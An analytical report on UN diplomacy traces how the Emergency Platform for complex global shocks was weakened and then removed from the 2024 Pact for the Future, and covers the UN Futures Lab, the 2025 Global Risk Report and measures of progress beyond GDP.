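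The third change mattered most. In Rev.2 Guterres was to develop the protocols "in consultation with Member States", but in Rev.3 he was to present them "for the consideration of Member States". Consultation would have let him hear governments' views and then decide for himself. Under the new wording, governments could send the protocols back, amend them or postpone a decision indefinitely. The co-facilitators did not require states to approve the protocols, but it is hard to imagine Guterres using them after a hostile reception.

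Hoffman reads the new wording differently, as implying that the protocols already existed. That is grammatically possible but unlikely. Guterres had planned to leave the detailed protocols until the Assembly gave its approval, which it had not yet done. Rev.3 also still listed what the protocols should contain, including the criteria for starting and ending a platform.

Hoffman also writes that governments anxious about sovereignty could find provisions for consulting them about any platform, including where it would be deployed. Neither Rev.2 nor Rev.3 has such a provision. Rev.2 provides for consultation on writing the protocols, and the word "consultation" no longer appears in the passage in Rev.3. Rev.3 also provides no basis for his statement that the Secretary-General "will have this power" to convene.

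These misreadings help to explain the forecast in Hoffman's brief that "some type of coordination mechanism will be agreed to." He believed that the successive changes had eased governments' concerns and that the drafts showed where governments were converging. The Stimson Center published the brief on 5 September, according to its page for Hoffman, and eight days later the co-facilitators removed the mechanism.

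The forecast was reasonable at the time, since platforms had appeared in four drafts in a row, but the same drafts could also have supported a more pessimistic one. From May onwards, the co-facilitators gave the Secretary-General less in each new draft and still did not have an agreement.

By the end of August, little remained to object to. Rev.3 would have given the Secretariat no power to act in a crisis. Guterres would have had to write protocols and bring them back to member states, and any government that disliked them would have had another chance to stop them. Fear of giving the Secretariat authority explains the loss of the request to convene better than what happened to the protocols. A government might still have worried that requesting protocols would commit states to platforms in principle, or not have wanted to repeat the argument the following year.

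### 27 August to 13 September

The co-facilitators had wanted to put a finished text under the silence procedure by early August, according to IISD (2024). They did not do so until 27 August, less than four weeks before the summit. Leendertse was temporarily absent, so her deputy, Thomas Zahneisen, was working with Gertze. In the United Nations letter that came with Rev.3, Gertze thanked delegations for suggesting compromise wording, much of which was now in the text, and gave all delegations until 1 p.m. on 3 September to object.

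At an online briefing for civil society groups on 5 September, the offices of the Assembly's president and the Secretary-General announced that states had broken silence on the Pact, according to IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024). IISD does not name the states or the paragraphs. It does report that several delegations broke silence in August on 20 paragraphs of the declaration on future generations, one of the Pact's annexes. There is no comparable public count for the Pact itself.

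Guterres was still asking for the Platform a week later. On 12 September, at an event convened by the leaders of Namibia and Germany, he called for "Emergency Platforms that swing into action automatically" and bring together the major players under agreed protocols. The United Nations' *Remarks to the Global Call on the Summit of the Future* (2024) restores the capital letters and includes "automatically", a word the co-facilitators had left out since January. He may have been making a last appeal, or he may not have known what they were about to cut.

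The co-facilitators circulated Rev.4, which contained neither platforms nor protocols, the next day, a Friday. Yang (2024), the Assembly's new president, told delegations they had until 5 p.m. on Monday to object. In their letter, the co-facilitators called Rev.4 their "best possible effort to bridge the different views" on the issues over which states had broken silence, according to IISD's *Updated Programme for the Summit of the Future Available* (2024).

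The co-facilitators said they had revised Rev.3 to deal with objections, and they cut more from the passage on shocks between Rev.3 and Rev.4 than at any earlier stage. This is the best available evidence that at least one government objected to the passage. It is still an inference, because the co-facilitators could have given up the platforms in exchange for a concession elsewhere in the Pact, or an ambassador could have complained to them privately without formally breaking silence.

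No public source names the states that wanted the passage cut. The like-minded group broke silence that month, which makes it an obvious candidate, but the publicly recorded break came later and concerned other subjects. Global Policy UN Watch's *Summit of the Future* (2024), a newsletter on UN negotiations, counts five revisions of the Pact, so at least one more draft followed Rev.4. Pakistan broke silence on Rev.5 for itself and fifteen others in the group.

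The sixteen objected to three paragraphs of Rev.5. One involved the principle that countries share responsibilities but some should carry more of the burden, which many rich countries wanted to limit to climate policy. The others were on restructuring government debt and on climate finance. None was about global shocks, and the co-facilitators had already removed the platforms. Some of the sixteen may well have objected to the platforms in Rev.3, but their objections to Rev.5 are not evidence that they did.

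There may be little record of the cut because of how the co-facilitators ran the talks. On the day of the adoption, Russia's delegate complained that there had not been "a single meeting" to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph, and that the co-facilitators had decided alone what to include (UN General Assembly, *3rd plenary meeting*, 2024). He was trying to delay the adoption and was introducing an amendment, which the Assembly then set aside, so his account is hardly neutral. Mexico's delegate replied that there had been many rounds of negotiations.

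Both statements could be accurate. Delegations can comment on successive drafts, which the co-facilitators revise between meetings, without ever all meeting to agree on a paragraph. A government can therefore ask for a cut without having to defend it to the countries that wanted the paragraph.

The request to Guterres in the adopted Pact differs from the one in Rev.4 only in small changes of style, so any government that tried to restore the platforms after 13 September failed. With nine days left, a supporter would have had to reopen a passage that the co-facilitators had just rewritten to win agreement, and put the rest of the text at risk.

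### What was left in Action 54

Yang submitted the final text, the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), on 20 September, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote two days later. Under Action 54, states promise to "strengthen the international response to complex global shocks" and ask the Secretary-General to consider approaches to strengthening the UN system's response "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States".

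Any approaches Guterres considers must support and complement the work of the UN's main organs, its coordination bodies and the agencies that respond to emergencies, without duplicating it. They must also respect the UN's existing role in coordinating humanitarian aid. Most of this wording comes from Rev.3, where it protected other bodies from the platforms. The clause that named the Security Council is gone, but the general protection still covers the Council because it is one of the main organs.

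Several parts of the earlier drafts survived around the request:

- The definition of a complex global shock, with the requirement from Rev.2 that it harm a significant proportion of countries as well as of people.
- The sentence from Rev.3 that an armed conflict does not by itself count.
- The principles of national ownership and consent.
- The statement that the UN has a central role in responding to shocks.
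- The promise to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening states, promoting coordination and engaging with others in a crisis.

The definition of a shock has no practical effect for now. Under Rev.1, the Secretary-General would have used it to decide when to convene a platform, but under Action 54 nothing happens when an event meets it. It could still be useful if states return to the subject, since they have already agreed on a definition. The wording also changed slightly and no longer says that a shock requires a "multistakeholder" response, the UN's term for one that includes companies and civil society groups alongside governments. The Secretary-General may still engage those groups as "relevant stakeholders".

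The promise about convening is more useful, though it gives the Secretary-General no new powers. The words "within existing authorities" still allow him to respond to the next shock as Guterres did in 2022. If a government complained, he could point out that all member states had promised to uphold his role.

The Secretary-General could probably also prepare some of the protocols, at least for the Secretariat's own departments and for agencies willing to lend staff. But Action 54 requires him to consult states about any new approach, and a government that had opposed the platforms could object that states had deliberately taken them out of the Pact. He lost advance approval, which would have given him a better chance of getting reluctant agencies and banks to follow a common plan.

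The request is also easy to satisfy, because states did not ask for a report, set a deadline or commit themselves to discussing the result. The Secretariat did not expect it to cost anything extra either. Just before the adoption, a Secretariat official gave the UN General Assembly a list of the paragraphs that would or might need more money. The list included the requests on measures of progress beyond GDP, which were part of a group expected to cost between $1.5 million and $1.8 million in total in 2025. It did not include the paragraph on global shocks, which comes immediately after those requests.

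Guterres had stopped mentioning platforms by this stage. Just before the summit, in *Remarks at the opening of the Summit of the Future's Action Days*, he said only that the Pact must lay the ground for reforming "how we respond to complex global shocks". After the Assembly adopted it, he told leaders that the Pact and its annexes included "measures to mount an immediate and coordinated response to complex global shocks".

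Guterres's word "coordinated" is defensible, because states recognised the need for a more coordinated response and promised to uphold the Secretary-General's role in it. The word "immediate" is not defensible, because Action 54 does not require anyone to act sooner in a crisis and its only measure is a request to consider the problem. Guterres was speaking at a celebration and had reason to be generous, but he was describing the Platform he had proposed rather than the adopted text. Russia's delegate, speaking against the adoption, had said that the Pact did not automatically create new mandates, which was a more accurate description of its text on global shocks.

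## Which states objected, and for what reasons

Cuba made the clearest public objection to the Emergency Platform. On 28 May 2024, at a closed meeting of ambassadors on the Pact's May draft, Cuba's delegate said the country was worried by "ideas that remain unclear for us, like the Emergency Platform". Cuba could not endorse the Platform without clarity on its design and functions. The American delegate, by contrast, welcomed "the call to develop protocols for emergency platforms". Global Policy UN Watch (2024) published excerpts from both statements.

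Hoffman writes more broadly that the most vocal supporters were Western and northern European countries, and that the strongest critics belonged to the G77 and China, though none of them seemed to dismiss the idea entirely. But he rarely names a government, and at one point he predicts what G77 states "are likely to contend" rather than reporting what they had said. His account is therefore more useful for understanding the arguments than for identifying which states made them.

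### Positions up to May 2024

The G77 and China first responded on 9 March 2023, the day Guterres launched his brief on the Platform, through a diplomat from Cuba, which chaired the bloc that year. The Group of 77 (2023) only took note of the brief and said it might comment later. It was firmer about procedure, saying that member states would make the final decision on the summit's subjects and results, might add subjects of their own, and should settle the summit's scope before negotiating anything. The delegates' silence on the brief's content means little because they had only just received it.

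Many developing countries were wary of the whole summit. *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue* (Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues, 2024) draws on 36 interviews, mostly with diplomats at the UN, held between November 2023 and May 2024. It reports that the G77 had asked to postpone the summit by a year. The bloc also insisted on halting preparations in the first half of 2023 so that governments could concentrate on that September's summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. G77 countries doubted that the Summit of the Future would bring real reform. They saw it as the Secretary-General's own initiative and thought that rich countries' ideas had influenced it.

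Uganda chaired the bloc in 2024. On 16 April its ambassador, Adonia Ayebare, told another closed meeting that the summit should not "impose a fait accompli" and that the UN must respect "intergovernmental decision-making", according to *UN* (Raja, 2024), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network. At the same meeting the EU's ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, wanted the Pact to concentrate on preventing and handling future crises. He said the UN had to convince its members that it could deal with them better than any country could alone. He also warned against duplicating work under way in other forums.

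In the published excerpt, the American delegate praised only the protocols in the May draft, not its request that Guterres convene platforms. The best-documented support for the passage was therefore for its weaker half. The request to convene was removed in July, but there is no evidence that the United States wanted this.

In their published remarks that May, the G77 and China asked for separate actions on poverty, hunger and the economic side of development, and did not mention emergency platforms. The published excerpt of the EU's remarks covered conflict prevention, peacekeeping and the next conference on development finance.

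In the United States, the strongest criticism came from outside the government. Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the Platform a "stunning attempted power grab" by the Secretary-General. Hoffman and Richard Ponzio answered him in a 2023 piece for the Stimson Center.

### The arguments and the replies

According to Hoffman, some developing countries insisted that the Platform must obey the Charter's ban on intervening in a state's internal affairs. Schaefer similarly warned, on behalf of the United States, that a Platform would issue "decrees" and pressure governments into cooperating. Hoffman and Ponzio replied that participation would be voluntary and the decisions non-binding. They compared the Platform to the Secretary-General's right to bring threats before the Security Council, which nobody seriously claims has weakened governments.

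They are right about the law, but their comparison slightly understates the pressure on poor countries. When a Secretary-General alerts the Council, its fifteen member governments can ignore the warning. A Platform would have put a poor country's government in a forum with the banks that lend to it, while UN staff tracked who had kept their promises. That government might not feel free to refuse to cooperate, even though it legally could.

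A second complaint was that the UN would act only when a crisis hurt rich countries. Hoffman mentions debt and inflation, which he writes began in donor countries but have done disproportionate damage in developing ones. He expects critics in the G77 to treat "complex global shock" as code for great-power interests. Their distrust has some basis, since by his figures only 2.3 per cent of COVAX vaccines went to places where the UN's humanitarian office works.

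This is among the better objections to the Platform, and its supporters never really answered it. The co-facilitators partly did so in May by adding that such shocks hit the poorest and most vulnerable people hardest. But that sentence only described global shocks, and would not have obliged a Secretary-General to convene a platform for a crisis that left rich countries unharmed.

Many delegations also considered activating a Platform a political decision and disliked leaving it to a single official, but their remedies conflicted. Some wanted fixed thresholds for activation, so that no Secretary-General could show favouritism. Others wanted indicators that would detect vulnerable groups hidden by national averages, and developing countries worried that they would have little say in choosing the indicators. Guterres had avoided thresholds because he thought such figures could mislead. Critics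 also wanted a report to the General Assembly after each Platform closed, which would have exposed a bad decision only after the event.

Critics who charged duplication argued that UN agencies already coordinate their work, so a Platform would only add a layer of administration. Guterres answered in the United Nations brief that it would be "a set of protocols" and not a standing body. How convincing this is depends on the crisis. The UN already has a system for coordinating humanitarian aid, and a Platform for a famine might well have interfered with it. But nobody has a comparable role when a cyberattack disrupts payments, shipping and hospitals at once. Some critics also worried that a Platform looking for complete solutions would intrude on other bodies' work. Others doubted that one instrument could suit every kind of crisis, a concern the co-facilitators partly addressed by switching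 to separate platforms.

Guterres wanted companies and civil society groups to take part. Hoffman reports that some governments objected because they took "civil society" and "multistakeholder participation" to mean favouring organisations with ties to rich countries. In the 2022 consultations on Our Common Agenda, before the Pact, states had already stressed their sovereignty when discussing how far civil society could participate, and few wanted dedicated contact points for it, according to Global Policy Watch's *CSO Participation at the UN* (2022).

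Aid figures support the critics. At a 2016 summit, donors promised to send a quarter of humanitarian aid through local and national organisations by 2020. Hoffman notes that the share peaked at 4.5 per cent in recent years and then fell by more than half. The case for including companies is that they own much of what a response needs, such as ships, laboratories and data networks. Critics who accepted this still asked who would hold companies to account, and wanted a code of conduct and legal commitments from participants.

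Other critics thought the Platform was too weak. It came with no new money, so they suspected it was a public relations exercise. Donors routinely leave more than a third of the UN's humanitarian appeals unfunded, and better coordination does not fill that gap. Hoffman replies that including companies might attract new donors, but this is speculative. Some G77 countries went further and argued that whoever causes a shock, for example through war or carbon emissions, should pay for the response. Western supporters would probably have abandoned the Platform if it had included such a clause. Even though the declaration on future generations was non-binding, the British delegate stated that it could not impose liability on anyone.

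Some feared a "permanent emergency", in which a platform never closed and diverted attention from other crises. Hoffman and Ponzio conceded that Schaefer had a point. Closing a platform too early could prolong a crisis, and closing it too late could drain resources from other relief work. The co-facilitators addressed this objection more fully than most others, by limiting platforms to a finite period and asking for criteria for ending them.

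Finally, some argued that the Secretary-General could already convene whomever he liked, and that a protocol would weaken this power by adding bureaucratic hurdles. They added that if he lacked the power, only a Charter amendment could grant it, but this overlooks Article 98 of the Charter. The argument about hurdles is serious. Once states had agreed criteria for a platform, a government could have cited them to oppose any informal initiative in a crisis that didn't meet them. Guterres's 2022 crisis group faced no such test. Someone could therefore oppose the Platform to protect the Secretary-General's freedom of action.

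### The Assembly debate of 7 October 2024

Two weeks after adopting the Pact, the Assembly held a debate in which governments could put remaining views on record. Twenty-four states and the EU spoke about the Pact, according to the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). None mentioned the Emergency Platform or global shocks.

In their speeches, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and Australia regretted that the Pact had no action on climate change and security. Switzerland also regretted the removal of a passage on intellectual property, and Egypt, Austria and South Africa complained about weak language on nuclear disarmament. Gertze, now speaking only for Namibia, regretted that states had not fully agreed on "some highly sensitive issues" but did not name them. No speaker complained about the platforms. The United States, the EU and Iran also submitted longer written statements,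 which may contain further objections.

Pakistan's ambassador spoke for the sixteen countries of the like-minded group. He criticised five paragraphs by number:

- Paragraph 19, on human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals.
- Paragraph 24(a), on preferential trade treatment.
- Paragraph 28(i), on money for adapting to climate change.
- Paragraph 76, on the UN's part in global economic governance.
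- Paragraph 80, on whether climate finance comes on top of other aid.

None of these is about global shocks. The group did make a general argument about sovereignty, regretting that the Pact did not mention sovereign equality or non-interference in internal affairs. On economic governance, however, it wanted the UN to have a stronger role, and it considered paragraph 76 contrary to the UN's authority under the Charter.

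Cuba, which had been unable to endorse the Platform in May, also combined objections with requests in its speech. Its delegate warned that new proposals on science, technology and the digital divide should not become an excuse to expand the UN's "bureaucratic apparatus", and said that the Pact must not erode the UN's intergovernmental nature. Yet he also asked the Secretary-General for a road map towards cheaper lending by development banks and, "without delay", proposals for a global fund on artificial intelligence.

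Venezuela's delegate, speaking about the Pact's annexes on digital technology and future generations, opposed new processes that not all member states had agreed to in advance. Syria's delegate objected to new mandates for the UN's human rights office and its commission on women, and said that any new mandate needed thorough negotiation and consensus. Iran took a similar position on human rights bodies and expressed a reservation about the term "preventive diplomacy", which covers much of what a Secretary-General does before a conflict starts.

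Russia addressed the Secretariat most directly, saying that the parts of the Pact to which states had formally objected "should not be viewed by the Secretariat as guidelines for actions". Its examples included nuclear disarmament, funding for the human rights office and the role of non-governmental organisations in decisions about technology. In its own speech, China praised the Pact and offered to help make the UN "more active and effective". Its only criticism of the Secretariat was in the group's statement, which it had joined.

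Western governments also had reservations. The American delegate said that nothing in the digital annex required a new UN office on artificial intelligence and that the United States "does not support such a concept". He added that the Pact "does not and cannot bind" the international financial institutions, and that government debt lay outside the UN's mandate and expertise. The EU warned against duplicating existing work on digital policy. Switzerland's delegate said that the reforms in the Pact were not yet decided and that member states would choose which ideas to pursue.

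The American position on the banks matters for the Platform because the United States is the largest shareholder in both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Washington seems very unlikely to agree that they should report to Guterres in a crisis. This may be one reason no draft included that duty, although the United States supported the protocols.

### What could explain the resistance

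Some governments resisted Secretariat authority fairly consistently across subjects, as would be expected if they objected to it on principle. At the May meeting, Cuba also asked why the Secretary-General should suggest improvements to the subsidiary bodies of the UN's Economic and Social Council, which it thought was a job for the council's members. Syria and Russia made similar arguments in October. But an objection on principle doesn't explain why Cuba made requests to the Secretary-General on the same day as the May meeting, or why Egypt and Pakistan sponsored the 2022 resolution welcoming his crisis group.

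Developing countries did not oppose a stronger UN in general. In 2023 the African states proposed negotiations at the UN on a binding tax convention. Baumann and colleagues report that the Assembly approved the proposal with 125 votes in favour, while almost every rich country voted against it. The tax convention differed from the Platform in that governments would negotiate it themselves, whereas the Secretary-General would have judged when a crisis called for a Platform.

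States seem to accept work by the Secretariat when they set the task, but to resist giving the Secretariat discretion. This pattern fits the loss of the standing authority and of the request to convene platforms much better than it fits the loss of the protocols.

A government might also have opposed the platforms so that it could trade its consent for progress on finance. The G77 and China had large financial demands, including a new issue of $500 billion in special drawing rights, the reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund creates for its members (Global Policy UN Watch, 2024). Such a trade could not have happened when the like-minded group broke silence over debt and climate finance, because the co-facilitators had already removed the platforms. An earlier trade is possible, but no participant has publicly described one.

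The evidence is much stronger that finance mattered more to most developing countries than the proposed platforms did. Speaking for the G77 and China when the Pact was adopted, Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, regretted that it fell short on climate finance, technology and training. She did not mention platforms, according to the South Centre's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2024). The bloc, which speaks for most of the world's governments, had little reason to defend a proposal that offered no new money. With so few committed defenders, a handful of opponents could have been enough to block it.

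Great-power rivalry may explain particular clauses, such as the co-facilitators' specification that an armed conflict alone was not a global shock. This followed arguments at the UN over the war in Ukraine. Russia had objected when the Assembly welcomed Guterres's 2022 crisis group on the war's effects. Baumann and colleagues describe a related dispute at the UN's food agencies in Rome, where Western governments sought support for condemning Russia's invasion as part of the discussion of food security. Developing countries refused because they thought this politicised the UN's development work.

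Russia could not win much support on its own, however. On the day of the adoption, it proposed adding that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists six co-sponsors: Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. The African Group opposed the amendment, and 143 countries voted with the group. Only five of the sixteen like-minded countries were among the sponsors, and China, Cuba and Pakistan were not. Many governments presumably voted to save the Pact rather than to reject a principle already in the Charter, so the result is better evidence of Russia's isolation than of governments' views on sovereignty.

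UN agencies also had a motive to resist, because a Platform might have taken the lead away from them and borrowed their staff. They have no vote in the Assembly, so they would have had to work through friendly governments. The growing list of protections for agencies in the drafts is consistent with this, but equally consistent with governments defending institutions on whose boards they sit, as Japan did in October when it wanted the banks' boards involved in carrying out the Pact. Hoffman thought the protections had satisfied the agencies by September. No agency's objection is on the public record, but the agencies' private comments on the 2023 brief would help show whether they influenced governments.

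Several states were angry about how the Pact was drafted. The like-minded group had wanted to negotiate it line by line, and Pakistan's ambassador said in October that the co-facilitators' method must not set a precedent. Venezuela called the adoption "forced". According to Global Policy UN Watch, Russia claimed that the text contained what Western countries had dictated. South Africa's delegate disagreed, calling the negotiations "intensive and transparent" and saying that everyone had had a chance to speak.

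This anger could have made governments readier to break silence, but they directed it at the whole Pact, most of which survived, so it cannot explain why the co-facilitators cut the platforms in particular. The most useful evidence would be the objections that governments submitted by the 3 September deadline, with any wording they proposed. If a government asked to delete the protocols and also demanded finance, that would point towards bargaining, while complaints about agencies' mandates would point towards the agencies or their boards. Without those objections, it is possible to say why several governments disliked the Platform, but not which of them had it removed.

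## 2021 to 2026: the Futures Lab and the global risk report

Guterres's executive office set up the Futures Lab in 2023, before serious negotiations on the Pact began, and he did not ask member states to approve it. They were able to drop the Emergency Platform because he had asked for their approval.

The Lab works on strategic foresight, the organised study of how the future might differ from what people expect. Foresight teams look for early signs of change and describe several contrasting futures, rather than trying to predict the most likely one as forecasters do, so that planners can check whether a policy would still work in each.

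### What Guterres proposed in 2021

In Our Common Agenda, Guterres proposed the Lab as a lasting source of expertise that would bring together the foresight work of separate UN agencies, study the long-term effects of policies, and report on major trends and catastrophic risks. He also promised member states a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years.

The report would have helped the Emergency Platform mainly before a crisis. If it had identified a long failure of satellite navigation as a serious risk for which few countries had prepared, the Secretariat could have added satellite operators to its contacts, put suitable engineers on the roster and run an exercise. A report published every five years is no use for detecting the start of a crisis. The Lab's analysts might have helped with that, since someone had to judge how severe and complex an event was before the Secretary-General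 could convene a Platform.

The Millennium Project, a network of futurists, surveyed experts online about five foresight ideas in Our Common Agenda, including the Futures Lab and the global risk report. It reported the results to the Secretary-General's executive office in *Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022). The other three ideas were the Summit of the Future, a special envoy for future generations, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council as a foresight body. The Charter created that council to supervise territories on their way to independence, so only member states could change its role, whereas a small team inside the UN did not need their decision.

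### Staff, money and control

UN officials made the early decisions about the Lab. In March 2023 a committee of senior officials from across the UN system agreed to expand its foresight network into a "community of practice", in which staff share methods and experience. According to UNSCEB, the board of heads of UN organisations, the Lab would lead the community and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, would coordinate it.

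A joint programme document by the UN Futures Lab (2024), dated 26 December 2024, gives the fullest account of the Lab's finances. The Lab's mandate is to help the UN system "and beyond" use foresight in planning, policymaking and decisions. Its central team, the Global Hub, has staff in New York, Geneva and Nairobi, and one passage also lists Helsinki. The team works through the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which runs projects for other UN bodies for a fee.

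The Lab requested $1,877,529 for 2025, all of it for UNOPS and none for the executive office. Staff costs made up $1,554,000 of the request, about 83 per cent. The total is close to the $1.9 million that the Netherlands gave for the 2022 crisis group, although the Dutch money was for two years. These figures do not show how much the Lab received.

It is unclear whether the Lab had a donor. In one part of the document, its managers explained how "Spain's contribution" would strengthen the Global Hub and benefit countries in the Global South, but in their list of risks they wrote that there were "currently no donors to the Global Hub". Perhaps Spain had promised money but not yet paid it, or the managers had copied the list from an older text. They rated the lack of donors as unlikely to cause trouble, but extreme in its effects if it did. They admitted that existing funds supported only "a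 low level of service", and hoped that other UN bodies would lend staff.

Member states have no vote on how the Lab is run. The executive office chairs its steering committee, which has equal numbers from that office and UNOPS and approves work plans and the allocation of money. The committee may invite donors as observers if they make this a condition of their funding. A government could therefore sit in on meetings by funding the Lab, an option closed to those that cannot afford it. Developing countries had already complained that rich countries' ideas shaped the summit, and this arrangement would do little to reassure them.

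### What the Lab has produced

The Lab's first substantial product was the *UN Strategic Foresight Guide*, published in December 2023. It explains the main concepts to UN staff, helps them choose among methods and takes them through a first project. By the end of 2024 the community of practice had about 2,250 members, and the Lab aimed to reach 3,000 by the end of 2025.

The Lab does much of its other work with partners. Its managers report that it supported the UN Environment Programme's 2024 foresight report and the UN disaster-risk office's 2025 global assessment. With the Secretariat's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), it launched an artificial intelligence tool that scans for early signs of change, according to the department's *DESA Highlights Report 2025* (2025). With the International Science Council, it also published *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight in Action*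 (2025), a collection of case studies from developing countries.

Two items in the work plan for 2025 were closer to the Lab's original connection with emergencies. One was "support to crisis situations"; the managers counted 30 of these by 2024 but named none. The other was to supply insights to the secretariat of the committees where the Secretary-General's senior officials prepare decisions. If foresight has changed how the UN responds to a crisis, it probably did so through one of these, but there is little public record of either.

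The managers' targets mostly measure activity. They planned to publish 15 scans for emerging issues in 2025, up from three, and to reach 35 member states instead of 20. They also planned to raise the "level of increase of multilateral system resilience" from 30 to 50 in twelve months, but gave no unit. Their planned evaluation had a better focus because it would examine how far the Lab's tools and events were leading to new policies or changes in behaviour, which can't be determined from the numbers of members, tools and events.

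### Foresight in the drafts of the Pact

While the Lab was producing its first work, diplomats were negotiating what the Pact should say about foresight. The topic fell under "UN 2.0", Guterres's programme for modernising UN staff's skills in data, digital technology, innovation, behavioural science and foresight. IISD's *UN 2.0 Strengthening Capacities of the UN Today and Tomorrow* presents the programme as a change of culture as much as of skills.

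In the United Nations' zero draft, states would have welcomed the Secretary-General's vision of a UN 2.0 as a way to help developing countries build up their science and technology. In Rev.1, of May 2024, the co-facilitators moved the subject to the chapter on global governance, where states would "request" Guterres to continue carrying out his vision. In July they softened this in Rev.2, where states would "support" him, including through UN 2.0 (United Nations, Action 46). By 13 September, in Rev.4, states were merely "noting the UN 2.0 vision".

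The wording changed again over the following week. The United Nations draft that went to the Assembly on 20 September dropped the name UN 2.0 and all mention of Guterres's programme, but its commitment to the skills he wanted UN staff to learn was firmer than in Rev.4. In Action 45(a) of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, the states decide to make the UN more agile, "in particular by enhancing the Organization's capabilities" in strategic foresight and four other fields.

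The zero draft mentions neither the Futures Lab nor the risk report, and the clauses on foresight in Rev.1, Rev.2, Rev.4 and the adopted Pact do not mention them either. The annex on future generations also covered foresight, but mainly as a task for governments. Under the United Nations' *Zero draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), states would use "science, data and strategic foresight" in their own long-term planning and in regional and global policy.

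### Whether states opposed the Lab

Governments could comment on the Lab in the 2022 discussions of Our Common Agenda, but nobody is known to have asked the Assembly to approve it, and no government is known to have objected to it publicly. Governments may have approved of the Lab or been indifferent to it, or few diplomats may have noticed a small team with a technical job.

There are signs of both goodwill and indifference. On 21 September 2024, the day before the Assembly adopted the Pact, the Lab and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a foresight event with Spain at UN headquarters. According to the UN Futures Lab's *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight to Safeguard Future Generations* (2024), the panel included government representatives and Guy Ryder, the Secretary-General's head of policy.

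Earlier that year, campaigners for future generations had found diplomats in New York much less interested. The *Action Package*, a campaign guide from the School of International Futures (SOIF) in Britain, reports "a lack of enthusiasm" for mechanisms to carry out the declaration on future generations. The campaigners asked governments for a strong declaration, a forum and a UN envoy to help coordinate foresight across the UN. The envoy's job would overlap with the Lab's, but the Lab was not among their main requests, perhaps because it already existed.

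The Lab is weak evidence that states tolerate the Secretariat as long as it only studies things. Unlike the Emergency Platform, it gave the Secretary-General no new role in a crisis, and it also didn't need the states' agreement. Had Guterres asked the Assembly to establish the Lab, some governments might have wanted to control its subjects, its staff or its choice of partners. The retreat from requesting UN 2.0 to merely noting it suggests that even a staff training programme could lose support once delegations had to agree on the wording.

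### The Global Risk Report of July 2025

Guterres also went ahead with a risk report. The UN released it on 3 July 2025, according to *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, an article by The Independent Panel, which had reviewed the world's handling of Covid-19. The Secretary-General's executive office oversaw the writing, as it had overseen the Lab's creation. The report is clearly the nearest thing to the one he proposed in 2021, though the title no longer includes "strategic foresight". In his message on the *UN Global Risk Report* web page, Guterres calls the report "inaugural", which implies that more will follow.

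The findings in the United Nations' *Global Risk Report* come mostly from a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, from governments, companies, civil society and universities. Respondents rated the importance of 28 risks, considered how the risks affect one another, and judged how well international institutions had prepared for them. Eleven risks, in four groups, came out as both very important and poorly prepared for, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. Respondents consistently thought that governments would deal with risks better together than alone. The report also includes four scenarios, which range from breakdown to a more prosperous and safer world.

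IISD's headline on the results put artificial intelligence and other new technologies first, while *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reported that environmental dangers dominated the list of concerns. The difference probably comes from the two questions. Respondents worried a great deal about climate change and pollution, but thought the world was especially unready for pandemics, events in space and new technologies.

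A survey like this is useful for showing what informed people fear and which fears they share. It does not estimate how likely a disaster is, and its 1,100 answers from 136 countries average about eight per country. Respondents rated the world's preparedness for pandemics 4.2 out of 7, but that score would not help a health minister decide whether to buy ventilators or train more nurses.

The report also came too late for the Emergency Platform, which states had removed from the Pact ten months earlier, so there were no agreed protocols to revise in light of its findings. According to Dawn, the report ends with Guterres calling for a task team to be created immediately. He had been able to form one in 2022 without asking the states.

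### The price of avoiding a vote

By acting alone, Guterres kept the Lab out of a negotiation in which a few governments could have weakened it or traded it away. He also saved time, since the Lab's guide came out nine months before the states adopted the Pact. This was a sensible choice for a small advisory team. The states would have had to agree to the obvious alternative, an Assembly mandate with money from the regular budget.

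Without that money, the Lab depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff while the whole UN is short of funds. The joint programme was due to end on 31 December 2025 unless the steering committee extended it. In announcing its *Updates on Foresight in the UN System* (2025) earlier that month, the Association of Professional Futurists still described the Lab as promoting foresight across the UN. This description is weak evidence of the Lab's condition and gives no information about its funding in 2026.

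The Lab's survival also depends on the Secretary-General. Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor could close the Lab as easily as Guterres opened it. Action 45(a) offers some protection, because a new Secretary-General who abandoned foresight would be ignoring a decision by member states. But a training course for UN staff or a different team under another name would probably satisfy that clause.

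Finally, governments have no duty to respond to the findings of the Lab or the risk report. The Lab's managers listed among their risks that member states might understand a global threat and still fail to act on it. Their remedy was to rethink how understanding leads to action. An Assembly resolution could have required the Secretary-General to present each risk report to member states and given them a fixed occasion to debate it. The resolution could not have made any government prepare for a pandemic, but governments that had done nothing would have had to attend the debate.

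## 2021 to 2026: measures of progress beyond GDP

Guterres could start the Futures Lab with a small team and without a vote, but he needed governments' cooperation for a new measure of national progress. Their statistical offices collect most of the data, and a measure has little effect if finance ministries and lenders ignore it. In the Pact, states agreed to work on such a measure. By December 2026, a group of experts had given them a list of 31 indicators, and they were preparing to negotiate what to do with it.

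### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period, mostly at market prices. Statisticians calculate it by the same rules everywhere, so anyone can compare Chile with Kenya, or this year with last. Its inventors did not intend it as a measure of welfare. According to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from such a figure.

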